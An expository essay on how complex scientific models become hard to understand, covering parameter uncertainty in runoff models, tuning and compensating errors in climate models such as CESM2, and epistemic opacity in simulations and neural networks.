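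In a 48-parameter model of how growth factors send signals inside a cell, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that fitting left the individual parameters very uncertain but still produced precise predictions. Measurements of the parameters one at a time would have to be extremely accurate and nearly complete to give equally precise predictions. The researchers therefore advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

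That advice works when the new prediction depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the old data. The runoff model accurately predicts runoff from the next storm on the unsealed catchment, because that runoff depends only on the product of the two fractions. Sealing the ground fixes one fraction, so the prediction then depends on the other, which the record never constrained. Yet questions about altered catchments like this one are among the main reasons for building physically based models.

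### Bonini's paradox

Charles Bonini, an American business scholar, published a computer simulation of a firm in 1963. Bonini's paradox, which later writers named after him, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. For example, a model that reproduced every detail of a catchment would be about as hard to understand as the catchment itself.

Parameters that the data cannot determine make the problem worse. If a detailed model predicts a flood peak that is too low, the cause could be the soil, the vegetation, the channels or the rainfall estimates, and adjusting any of them might improve the fit. Michel and colleagues argue that large physically based models escape refutation because each assumption is reasonable on its own, nobody can test them all separately, and adjusting a few parameters is enough to make the total flow match the measurements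 again. *When is a model a black box?*, a Systems Forecasting blog post about models of tumours and hearts, calls a complex mechanistic model "a black box of another sort" because it has too many working parts for anyone to spot an error.

The paradox has a limit, because a modeller can switch off the rain over one hill and rerun the storm, which nobody can do with the real hill. Such experiments can show how the model behaves, but not whether its parameter values are right for the catchment.

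### Calibrating to more than the flow

A flow record can fix only a few numbers, so one remedy is to use other records as well. A survey of the wet ground during a single storm would show whether about 50% or 25% of the example catchment was contributing, which decades of flow data could not show. Hrachowitz and Clark (2017), in *The complementary merits of competing modelling philosophies in hydrology*, recommend calibrating models to several variables at once and testing their parts separately where possible. Satellites can supply maps of snow cover and estimates of changes in total stored water. Checking against these data would rule out a model that matches the flow by simulating too much snow and too little groundwater.

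These data have problems too. A well measures the water table at a point, but the model calculates an average for a whole cell, so the two can differ even if the model is right. Beven adds that a satellite records radiation, and that converting this to soil moisture takes another model with uncertain parameters. Flow data can also be unreliable. In one fast-responding catchment in northern England, Beven and his co-workers found storms in which more water appeared to leave than had fallen as rain. A model that conserves water can't reproduce such a storm, and calibrating the model to that storm will distort its parameters.

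Michel and colleagues object for a different reason. They think a lumped model is for predicting flow at the outlet, and see no point in comparing its internal stores with field measurements. If users also want soil moisture, they argue, the modeller should start again and design a model for both. Their position is reasonable for a flood forecaster on an unchanged river, but it would not help the engineer with the culvert, who needs to know which part of the catchment produces the runoff.

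### Patterns and intermediate complexity

Ecologists have developed a general strategy for using several kinds of evidence, called pattern-oriented modelling, which Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling*. The modeller collects patterns seen in the real system at different scales, such as tree spacing, the mix of ages and how a forest recovers from a storm. The modeller uses these patterns to decide what to include in the model, and rejects structures and parameter values that fail to reproduce them together. A weak pattern may rule out few models by itself, but few wrong models are likely to match five patterns at once.

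The modeller then looks in the output for patterns that played no part in building the model. In BEFORE, a model of natural beech forest, neighbouring canopy trees differed in age by 60 years on average. Surveys made decades earlier turned out to contain the same pattern. This match is stronger evidence than another good fit, because nobody had adjusted the model to produce the pattern.

Wang and colleagues expect the strategy to lead to models of intermediate complexity. A model that is too simple leaves out essential processes, and one that is too complex is hard to calibrate, test and understand. They sketch a model's usefulness against its complexity as a curve with a hump in the middle. The curve isn't based on measurements, so a modeller can't use it to judge whether a given model has passed the peak. The list of patterns gives more practical guidance, since a process that helps to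 reproduce none of them is a candidate for removal.

### Detailed and lumped models together

Hrachowitz and Clark think that hydrologists have exaggerated the division between detailed and lumped models. Each grid cell in a detailed model is itself a small lumped model, and any lumped model that conserves water has some physical basis. Representing a whole catchment as a single store can be a sound simplification, because the store can describe a regularity that appears only at that scale, just as Darcy's law summarises flow through countless pores. They blame poor results mostly on how people apply models, particularly calibrating to flow alone and not testing alternative model structures.

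The useful amount of spatial detail depends partly on the climate. In cool, wet regions the ground stays close to saturated all year, so different parts of a catchment respond similarly and a lumped model, which averages over the catchment, may be enough. In warm, dry regions some slopes shed water while others can still absorb a whole storm, so a lumped model may fail to predict a flood.

Hrachowitz and Clark recommend lumped models mainly for routine prediction on particular rivers, and detailed ones for studying how processes interact, especially after a change in climate or land use. They also cite work in which detailed models with measured parameters, and no calibration, reproduced several aspects of a region's hydrology at once, which counts against any claim that such models can only fit curves. But when a detailed model is used to make predictions for a specific river, they want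 modellers to treat it as a hypothesis, replace fixed parameter values with narrow ranges and test it against measurements from inside the catchment. For the example catchment, this would mean keeping both 0.45 and 0.225 as possible values until someone had mapped the wet ground.

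## Coupling, tuning and patches in large simulations

Mapping the wet ground would remove some of the doubt about a catchment's parameters, but a large simulation can also be opaque in a way that no field survey would fix. Even if each module is clear on its own, once modellers have joined the modules, adjusted them to one another and patched the connections, nobody may be able to tell which module caused a good or bad result. The neural network for clouds in ICON was a mild case, because installing it required changes to parameters in other modules. Climate modellers and philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is.

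### How modellers assemble and tune a climate model

A climate model's "dynamical core" computes large-scale movements of air and heat from established physics. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, notes that modellers largely agree about this part. Their models differ in the parameterisations, such as those for clouds and convection, which modellers call "the physics". A cloud parameterisation typically has more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical meaning. For example, one parameter might control how much moisture the air takes up, and stand for a mixture of processes that the model does not resolve.

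Balaji and colleagues describe tuning in two stages. Modellers first adjust each parameterisation separately until it agrees well enough with observations or theory. They then couple the atmosphere to the ocean, land and ice, and adjust the parameters again until the whole model meets constraints that no module can meet alone.

The main constraint is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Averaged over the globe and the year, about 340 watts of sunlight arrive per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 100 of them. The other 240 must leave as infrared radiation, or the simulated planet will drift warmer or colder. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air upsets this balance by only about 4 W/m², so an error of even 1 W/m² matters.

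The second stage can change a parameter for reasons that have little to do with the process it describes. The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), developed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), has a parameter for the size at which cloud ice turns into snow. When modellers ran CESM2 on a grid with cells about twice as wide, they had to lower this size from 500 to 200 micrometres, along with another cloud parameter, to restore the energy balance.

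Balaji and colleagues mention a model from a US government laboratory that, once coupled, had a higher climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) than its developers had expected from work on the components. Some effects of a parameter on ocean circulation appear only after about 100 simulated years, so a team that tunes by hand can try few of the possible settings.

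### Two cloud errors that cancel

Suppose a model's low clouds reflect too little sunlight, so the planet absorbs 4 W/m² too much. The developers see the simulated climate drifting warmer but don't know the cause. They make ice fall faster out of high clouds, which thins those clouds and lets more infrared escape. They stop when the energy budget balances. The high clouds now let out 4 W/m² too much, so the model has two errors that offset each other.

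Later, another team writes a better module for low clouds, with no error. In the table, a positive number means the planet keeps too much energy. The temperatures are based on a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, so an error of 4 W/m² eventually shifts the global temperature by about 3 °C.

| Low clouds | High clouds | Total error (W/m²) | Eventual temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old module (+4) | Tuned to compensate (−4) | 0 | None |
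| Corrected (0) | Tuned to compensate (−4) | −4 | 3 °C too cold |
| Old module (+4) | Corrected (0) | +4 | 3 °C too warm |
| Corrected (0) | Corrected (0) | 0 | None |

Correcting either module alone makes the whole model worse. A team that judges the new low-cloud module by the simulated temperature will reject it, even though the module is correct.

More detailed observations can expose these errors. Satellites measure reflected sunlight and outgoing infrared separately, and the original model would be wrong by 4 W/m² on each. If both errors were in reflected sunlight instead, with clouds too dim in the subtropics and too bright near Antarctica, the global totals would match the observations, and the modellers would need a map of reflected sunlight to find the errors. Errors that cancel within one region are even harder to find.

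Cancelling errors also make projections unreliable, because they may not cancel in a different climate. If warming removed a quarter of the low clouds and their error shrank in proportion, that error would fall from +4 to +3 W/m² while the high-cloud error stayed at −4. The model would then lose 1 W/m² too much to space and underestimate the warming. This is a case of equifinality, because a model with both errors matches today's energy budget as well as a model with neither.

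### Fuzzy modularity, kludges and entrenchment

Confirmation holism is the philosophical view that assumptions can be tested only in groups. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that complex climate models face a form of it. They give three reasons.

The first is what they call fuzzy modularity. A climate model's modules interact throughout the run, so nobody can work out its output by adding up what each module does alone. Clouds, for example, alter the radiation reaching the ground, which alters the ground's temperature, which alters the evaporation that supplies the clouds. O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that Lenhard and Winsberg also use "fuzzy" for the way people build models. Developers test a new parameterisation inside the existing model, so its settings come to depend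 on the modules already there.

Another reason is kludging. A kludge is a clumsy patch that makes a program work but is so poorly understood that nobody knows when it will fail. It improves the model's performance at the time, by the measures then in use, but may do harm after the next change.

Their third reason is generative entrenchment, the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for early choices that later parts come to depend on. A developer may want to remove an old kludge, but by then other code may rely on it.

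Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that modellers lack "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. They consider this understanding extremely difficult or even impossible to achieve. They also expect different models to keep making different forecasts, because no group can find out which components of its model to replace.

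Lenhard and Winsberg cite as evidence the early projects that systematically compared climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989, aimed partly to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to their components. Its reviewers conceded in the late 1990s that some errors remained unexplained, and a successor project largely dropped this aim. The models' forecasts have not converged since then. According to *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2*, the recent generation of models has climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, a much wider range than earlier generations had. Lenhard and Winsberg predicted this kind of disagreement, but a shortage of observations could also produce it.

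### Whether tuning and patching must erode modularity

Lenhard's later paper extends the argument from climate models to simulation in general. He thinks the techniques that make simulations successful also erode their modularity.

His argument about tuning begins with the fact that a parameterisation has no definite behaviour until its parameters have values. Modellers choose those values by looking at the whole model, and they adjust one parameter while taking the others as given, so gaps and mistakes elsewhere in the model affect the choice. When they tune well, the errors compensate for one another, and the module no longer makes sense outside the model in which it was tuned. A better-founded cloud scheme then needs years of development before it can compete with a well-tuned predecessor, as in the table above.

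Lenhard finds the same trade-off in quantum chemistry. Density functional theory is a way of calculating the properties of molecules without solving the full equations of quantum mechanics. Versions with few adjustable parameters worked for simple crystals but were too inaccurate for most chemistry. Adding many more parameters brought success around 1990, but made it hard to work out why the predictions were right.

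His example of kludging is a group of chemical engineers who were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel vessel used in processing. Their simulation included proprietary software that specialists knew to be poor and whose code the engineers could not see. To compensate, they altered their own code until the combined program gave the expected results in known cases. The alterations had no theoretical justification and would probably have to change if the supplier fixed the software.

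The argument about tuning seems stronger than the one about kludges. Modellers have to choose parameter values, and when nobody can measure them, the whole model's output is often the best guide. Even so, the erosion varies from module to module, and it has hardly affected the clear-sky radiation code, which specialists can check against a reference calculation. Kludges, by contrast, arise from deadlines, budgets and borrowed software, and Lenhard accepts that they aren't necessary in principle. Programmers can restructure old code, and O'Loughlin notes that climate modelling centres sometimes do large rewrites.

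### Climate models with very high sensitivity

Climate modellers had an unplanned test of these claims in 2019, when several new models warmed far more than their predecessors in response to doubled carbon dioxide. *Assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* counted eight with a sensitivity above 5 °C. One was CESM2, at about 5.3 °C, up from 3 to 4 °C in its two previous versions. *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (2019) noted that this was above the best-estimate range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, although the model reproduced the present climate very well.

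The record of recent warming could not show whether the high value was realistic. During the twentieth century, greenhouse gases warmed the climate while aerosols, fine particles from smoke and industry, cooled it. A model that responds too strongly to both can still match the observed warming because the two errors offset each other.

Modellers therefore turned to the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when carbon dioxide was much lower and ice sheets covered much of the northern continents. The global cooling was 4.4 to 6.8 °C, according to one estimate from traces of past sea temperatures. CESM2 simulated more than 11 °C. *Assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity* attributed the excess to how clouds in the new atmosphere model changed the reflection of sunlight.

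To find out which part of the cloud code was responsible, researchers reran the ice age simulation, replacing one new scheme at a time with its older version. They used the coarser grid to save computing time and a simplified ocean to calculate the sensitivity, so the values for CESM2 itself differ from those above.

| Version of the atmosphere model | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
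|---|---|---|
| CESM2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| With the older scheme for the formation of ice crystals | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| With the older scheme for cloud droplets and ice | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| With the older schemes for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Older atmosphere model | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| CESM2 without a cap on the number of ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| CESM2 with shorter time steps for cloud processes | 8.2 | 4.8 |
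| CESM2 with both of these changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Going back to either of the old ice schemes fixed most of the problem. But the new schemes had a firmer basis in theory and gave a more realistic mix of liquid and ice in clouds, so the researchers kept them and searched the code for the cause.

They found a cap on the number of ice crystals, which earlier developers had added to stop the old scheme from creating too many over its long time steps. Nobody updated the cap when developers added the new scheme for crystal formation. The new scheme could still add to the mass of ice but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals grew artificially large and fell out of the clouds too quickly. Each piece of code made sense in the model it was written for. This is close to what Lenhard and Winsberg mean by entrenchment, except that here nothing prevented developers from removing the old code.

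Removing the cap lowered the sensitivity but raised the number of crystals over the northern middle latitudes to roughly ten times the observed value. The researchers then shortened the time step for cloud processes from 10 minutes to 75 seconds, which brought the number back down and reduced the sensitivity further. Most of that further reduction did not come from the drop in crystal numbers, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

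The revised model has a sensitivity of about 4 °C and reproduces the warming of the twentieth century. Its simulated ice age is 6.7 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate after 500 years and still cooling slightly, which puts it at the cold edge of the estimate. Its cloud cover and mix of liquid and ice match satellite data better than those of CESM2, but its cloud effects on sunlight and infrared match slightly worse. The researchers also retuned two parameters and added a looser cap of 1,000 crystals per litre to keep the upper atmosphere realistic. Because they used the ice age to choose among versions, agreement with it is no longer an independent test of the result.

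### Better clouds and a less realistic sensitivity

*Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference paper on the episode, addresses how a model can get a worse sensitivity from more realistic clouds. Part of the explanation is that a given amount of water reflects more sunlight as many small droplets than as fewer, larger ice crystals, according to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research. Warming turns some cloud ice into liquid, which brightens the clouds and slows further warming. The older model had too much ice in its clouds over the Southern Ocean, so this effect slowed its warming too much. CESM2 started with more liquid there and had less ice to convert. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* likewise found that the formation of ice crystals affects CESM2's sensitivity mainly through the global balance of liquid and ice.

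If another cloud process amplified warming too much, the excess ice in the older model could have hidden the error, as the high clouds hid the low clouds' error in the example. *Fixing High-ECS Models* raises the concern that the repair might also work only because something else in the model compensates for it.

Tuning also contributed to the original problem. According to *High Climate Sensitivity*, part of the rise came from adjusting the model to reproduce twentieth-century warming, because changes that made it less sensitive to aerosols also altered how its clouds responded to warming. *The Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* attributes the rise mainly to fairly small changes in parameters for cloud processes and for the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The replacement experiments support the explanation for cloud processes but give little support to the one for the lowest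 layer, since restoring the older schemes for turbulence and shallow clouds hardly changed the result.

### O'Loughlin's reply

O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg are too pessimistic, because climate modellers regularly diagnose errors. In one case, scientists at NCAR found that their model became too warm when they gave it new data on emissions. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the fault to the components that produce clouds.

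He finds successes even in AMIP. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues calculated the ocean heat transport that 15 atmosphere models implied. In some models, heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed one, the heat flowed in the right direction. This tested the diagnosis, although it did not show what was wrong with each model's cloud scheme.

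Another AMIP study compared four models descended from the same code, three of which still shared a convection scheme. The researchers thought these three might make similar errors, but their errors differed. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more than the shared scheme.

O'Loughlin gives a different explanation for why AMIP left errors unexplained. AMIP's 31 groups had built their models independently, so any two models differed in dozens of ways, and most knowledge of a model stayed with the team that built it. He therefore recommends comparing three or four models with their developers present, and keeping a shared list of past errors, their causes and how modellers found them.

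He also objects that the definition of analytic understanding is obscure. However well modellers trace an error to the clouds, a critic can still ask whether the clouds cause 100% or 50% of it. The experiments with CESM2 support this objection. Restoring the older scheme for ice crystals lowers the sensitivity by 2.3 °C, and restoring the older one for droplets and ice lowers it by 1.8 °C. These reductions add up to 4.1 °C, but restoring the whole older atmosphere model lowers the sensitivity by only 2.4 °C. The two schemes act on the same ice, so their effects probably overlap, although other differences between the models may also contribute.

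The percentages therefore depend on which scheme a modeller replaces first, but the same problem arises even in very simple models. The runoff model in the previous section multiplies a contributing area by a runoff fraction, and nobody can say what percentage of the runoff comes from the area. That model is still understandable, so requiring such percentages is too strict a standard for understanding.

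O'Loughlin is more convincing than the sceptics on the weaker and more useful question of whether modellers can find a fault and fix it, since CESM2's modellers did both. Sceptics can still object that the search took a lot of effort, the repair needed new tuning, and nobody can rule out a compensating error elsewhere.

### Learning from calibration

Balaji and colleagues argue that calibration is one of the main ways modellers come to understand their models, because a team that adjusts one part and watches the others respond learns how the coupled system works. They admit that tuning by hand can leave errors that offset each other, and recommend a more systematic method called history matching.

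Like GLUE, history matching keeps every set of parameters whose results do not clearly disagree with the evidence. Researchers in the HighTune project applied it to a scheme for turbulence and shallow clouds. They simulated several kinds of cloud on a grid fine enough to resolve the larger eddies. They then ran the scheme for a single column of air under the same conditions, used emulators to explore many parameter values, and rejected those that did not match the fine simulation. They used only the remaining values in the global model, and eliminated more of them by comparing its results with satellite data.

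Testing the part first limits how far errors can cancel. In the earlier example, let a be the error from low clouds and b the error from high clouds, both in W/m². If the modellers check only that the total, a + b, is within 1 of zero, they will accept errors of +4 and −4, or of +40 and −40. If they first require a to be between −1 and 1, the check on the total then limits b to between −2 and 2. If no parameter values pass both checks, they learn that the equations need changing.

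The method depends on reference simulations that disagree with one another about turbulence and the details of cloud droplets. Some cloud processes take place over thousandths of a millimetre, and Balaji and colleagues expect these to remain too small for any grid to resolve. Early results also suggest that compensating errors may persist in coupled models, though history matching may help to detect them.

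Modellers learn from calibration how changes to a model affect its output, for example that a change in falling ice cools the tropics. This is like learning what a switch does on one of Ashby's boxes. It helps the team predict the model's behaviour and repair it, but doesn't by itself explain why the change has that effect. O'Loughlin adds that knowledge of how a team tuned its model largely stays at the team's institution, so it does little to explain why two models differ.

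### Held's hierarchy of models

Held's 2005 essay describes a growing gap between simulating the climate and understanding it. Modellers include as much as they can in their simulations, but leave most things out of the models they use to understand the climate. Held thought there were too few models of intermediate complexity to connect the two kinds. He considered this a practical problem, because a team that does not know which features of a convection scheme cause an error has to search for a remedy partly at random. He argued that comparing complex models would not help enough unless researchers also simplified them.

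Held's remedy is a hierarchy of models, in which researchers add or remove one source of complexity at a time. O'Loughlin quotes an earlier version from the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whose 1979 "first law of climate modeling" allowed no more than one change at a time. Held compared the hierarchy to the organisms that biologists study, from bacteria to fruit flies, mice and people. Biologists made rapid progress because many of them studied the same few species. Climate scientists have to build their own simple cases and persuade colleagues to use them.

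Held therefore asked for "elegant" models, only as elaborate as needed to capture one source of complexity. One example simulated a planet with a uniform surface and moist air but no clouds. Water vapour released heat when it condensed but had no effect on radiation, so researchers could study the heating by itself. The pattern of tropical rain was distinctly different under each of three convection schemes. Held did not want to simplify the models used for forecasts, which may need a great many details to be useful.

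In *A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (2017), Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues described many models of intermediate complexity. They found that these models could not all be ranked on a single scale, because a model can be simple in one respect and realistic in another, so they proposed separate scales for six components.

| Component | Simplest version | Most realistic version | Number of versions |
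|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of the air | None | Fully compressible flow | 4 |
| Rotation of the planet | None | Full effect on a sphere | 4 |
| Ocean | Same fixed temperature everywhere | Moving currents | 5 |
| Surface | Water only | Real land and ice | 4 |
| Convection | Dry air | Moist convection on a fine grid | 5 |
| Radiation | Fixed heating and cooling | Calculated across the spectrum | 4 |

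Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 6,400 combinations, though not all of them make sense. Researchers can use the scales to test an explanation by removing the supposed cause. For example, the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet, and one explanation is that melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces. A simulated planet covered by water, with no ice or land, still warmed most near the poles. Melting is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may well add to it on the real Earth.

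Simplifying a model does not always make it easier to understand. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that climate sensitivity remained as uncertain on simulated planets without land as on realistic ones. In one very simple setup, with no rotation and a uniform surface temperature, sensitivity could vary by a factor of two depending only on the size of the simulated area.

The hierarchy was most complete for mid-latitude weather, where researchers could move in clear steps from a dry atmosphere to Held's moist one. A similar series for the tropics was possible but unfinished. Neither included an elegant model in which clouds form and interact with radiation. Held had called for such a model 12 years earlier, but it still did not exist. Researchers traced CESM2's fault to its clouds using the full model, and their ice-age comparison in the table required 1,600 simulated years.

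## Why a model can be opaque when all of it is open to inspection

The researchers who traced CESM2's high sensitivity to an outdated cap on ice crystals could read every line of the model's code. They still had to search for the cap, and they could not fully explain why shorter time steps also lowered the sensitivity. Philosophers call this difficulty epistemic opacity. Some attribute it to the number of calculations in a simulation, others to ignorance of why a model succeeds or fails. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because nobody assigns a meaning to their parts.

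### Too many steps to check

Paul Humphreys brought the term into philosophy in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. In many simulations, he wrote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". He repeated his formal definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits.

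Opacity in this sense depends on who is looking and when. A ten-year run of the leaking bucket takes about 7,300 calculations, two for each day. The run is opaque to a hydrologist who has just received the results, but the hydrologist could check every calculation in about 20 hours, at ten seconds each. A global climate model with 20 million grid points and 3 million time steps makes 60 trillion grid-point updates, which would take about 1.9 million years to check at one per second.

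Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish having access to the steps of a computation from being able to survey them. If a computer discards numbers before anyone reads them, people lack access to those steps. Saving every number would give them access, but no one could survey all the numbers in a lifetime.

People can still know something about a result without checking every step. Durán and Formanek compare this to mathematics, where nobody can inspect every whole number but a proof by induction can establish a fact about all of them. Similarly, the bucket's second equation adds the rain and subtracts the outflow every day, so a run of any length conserves water apart from rounding errors. Proving that a climate model has the right sensitivity is much harder.

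Humphreys thought that computers were displacing people from the centre of scientific knowledge. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, reports that Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss were more sceptical and held that the new problems simulations raise are mostly mathematical or psychological. Scientists still have to decide when to believe a result that nobody has checked in full, although the limit on how many sums one person can check does look psychological.

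### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons an algorithm may be opaque. A company or state may keep it secret, the person inspecting it may lack the technical training to understand it, or the characteristics and scale of machine learning may make it hard to understand. Publishing the code ends the secrecy, and a programming course can supply the training, but neither makes a large network easy to follow.

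US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describe it as opaque because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. A court order could therefore make COMPAS transparent.

### Not knowing why a model works

In 2018 Eric Winsberg, who had earlier developed the idea of fuzzy modularity with Lenhard, described a different kind of opacity. He called climate models opaque "to some degree" because their developers and users do not always understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. This kind of opacity does not depend only on the number of steps.

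A line-by-line radiation calculation has too many steps for anyone to check, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. It is much less opaque in Winsberg's, because specialists know that its accuracy comes from treating each absorption line separately and from good laboratory data. An ARX model with four parameters can be opaque in Winsberg's sense but not in Humphreys's, because a hydrologist can calculate its forecast by hand in a minute and still not know why it does well in winter and badly in spring.

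Winsberg's kind of opacity can also decrease without the model getting any smaller. Once the researchers found CESM2's cap, they knew what caused much of the high sensitivity, even though each run involved as many calculations as before.

### Algorithm, code and run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. In the bucket model, the algorithm is the pair of equations. A programmer who understands them might still write code that releases water before adding the day's rain. With 40 mm in the bucket and 10 mm of new rain, the program would give a flow of 4 mm instead of 5 mm. Even with correct code, someone might supply the rain record in inches, so that 10 mm of rain entered the bucket as 0.39 mm.

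A large model can be clear at one of these levels and opaque at another.

| Level | Climate simulation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Modellers know each module's equations, but not always how the modules act together | Programmers know the training rule, but not what procedure the trained weights carry out |
| Code | Old patches may survive unnoticed, like CESM2's cap | The program may be short and clear, since most of the complexity is in the weights |
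| Run | Results depend on the grid, time step, input data and computer | Results depend on the starting weights, the training data and their order |

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes an error that reading the training program would not reveal. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. To find the error, a researcher has to examine the data. Creel recommends seeking the form of transparency most useful for the task.

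### Parts with and without an assigned meaning

A climate modeller decides before the first run that one module represents clouds and another represents radiation. Tuning can make these meanings less exact. In the earlier example of cancelling errors, the modellers made ice fall faster to compensate for low clouds that were too dim, so the setting for falling ice also reflected an error in the clouds.

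The units of a neural network start with random weights and no meaning, and acquire their roles in training. Humphreys later called the difficulty of interpreting what such a network represents "representational opacity". Ratti relates this difficulty to the difference between local and distributed representation. In a scientific model, most variables each stand for one thing, as S stands for stored water in the bucket. In a network, many units may together represent one feature of the world, and each of them may also help to represent other features.

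Suppose that two units in a river network have these values:

u₁ = 0.6 × soil water + 0.8 × snow

u₂ = 0.8 × soil water − 0.6 × snow

With 50 mm of soil water and 100 mm of snow, u₁ is 110 and u₂ is −20. The next layer can recover both quantities exactly, the soil water as 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 50 and the snow as 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ = 100. The network therefore contains both quantities, although neither unit represents soil water or snow by itself. Setting either unit to zero makes both recovered values wrong. A real network may mix many more quantities in nonlinear ways, and some of them may not match any concept that hydrologists use.

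Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerated how much this reduces the human role in science. Opacity does stop biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer, because they need to connect a network's parts to genes and processes. But those who only want to sort tumours into types can check the network's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and decide how to weigh missed tumours against false alarms. Ratti adds, however, that biologists who adopt these tools may come to favour prediction and classification over the search for mechanisms, in which case opacity would influence which questions they ask.

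### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Doboszewski and Elder give a cosmological example of the second kind. Researchers trained a network on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and it could estimate a universe's density of matter to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. The network may have learned peculiarities of one family of simulations instead of a general relation between galaxies and matter, but its opacity makes this hard to establish.

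In a tuned simulation, it can also be unclear how a parameter got its value and what that value represents. A team may remember how it arrived at a cloud parameter and still not know what the final value represents. With a few dozen parameters, the team can keep notes on why it made each change. A program training a neural network may adjust every weight thousands of times, and a complete log would record the changes without the reasons for them.

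### Whether learning has to stay opaque

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change in training and of related behaviour, such as how quickly training settles. Researchers face it even when they have the program, the data and every weight. Stein and Raidl trace it to feedback, sensitivity to the initial weights and dependence on the training data, and compare these with properties of complex systems in nature.

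The two-parameter runoff model is a useful test of this argument. Let a be the contributing area fraction and b the runoff fraction, and suppose the records show that 20% of the rain runs off. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, reduces the squared error (ab − 0.2)² by repeatedly making small changes:

change in a = −2ε(ab − 0.2)b

change in b = −2ε(ab − 0.2)a

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each parameter's change depends on the other's current value, which creates feedback. If ε is 0.1, a starts at 0.9 and b starts at 0.1, the first step adds 0.0022 to a and 0.0198 to b.

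The starting values determine which of the equally good fits training reaches. With very small steps, training from 0.9 and 0.1 ends near 0.92 and 0.22, while training from 0.5 and 0.5 ends near 0.45 and 0.45. Both results reproduce the 20% runoff, but they would give different predictions once developers sealed the ground.

This training can still be understood, however. With very small steps, a² − b² hardly changes, so we can calculate the end point from the starting values. Feedback and dependence on starting values and data are therefore not enough to make learning opaque. Stein and Raidl need evidence that these properties make learning opaque in realistic networks, which have far more weights and stronger nonlinearities.

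Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with the logistic map, a simple model of population growth. Repeating the rule "next x = 4x(1 − x)" ten times gives about 0.53 from a start of 0.51 but about 0.996 from a start of 0.52. Their evidence from networks is less direct, because it comes mainly from two studies that compared distributions for drawing random initial weights, not slightly different sets of weights. In the 2010 study, by Glorot and Bengio, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In the 2015 study, a network trained successfully with one distribution but not with another. They consider these changes of distribution small, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

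Part of the effect also has an explanation. A common function for neurons, the hyperbolic tangent, flattens out for large inputs. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.01 at an input of 3. The updates are proportional to the slope, so weights feeding a neuron in the flat region may change about 100 times more slowly. A researcher who knows this can avoid initial weights that push many neurons into that region, so in this case the opacity about learning has been partly reduced.

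The argument about feedback is more tentative. In natural systems, feedback often leaves scientists with equations they cannot solve, so they have to study an approximate simulation. In machine learning, the program is an exact description of training, but researchers lack a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve, so they run experiments and generalise from them. Stein and Raidl cite criticisms that many such experiments favour the result the researchers want, use vague concepts or rely on statistical assumptions that do not hold. Better experiments could correct much of this even if the feedback remained.

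Stein and Raidl have stronger evidence that training depends on the data. In a 2009 study, researchers trained a network to recognise simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and then more varied ones. The network's performance on new shapes depended on when they switched. In 2017 Koh and Liang showed that an invisible change to one training image could flip a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. No one could have foreseen this by looking at the image, but the effect was not entirely unpredictable, because Koh and Liang had calculated which change to make.

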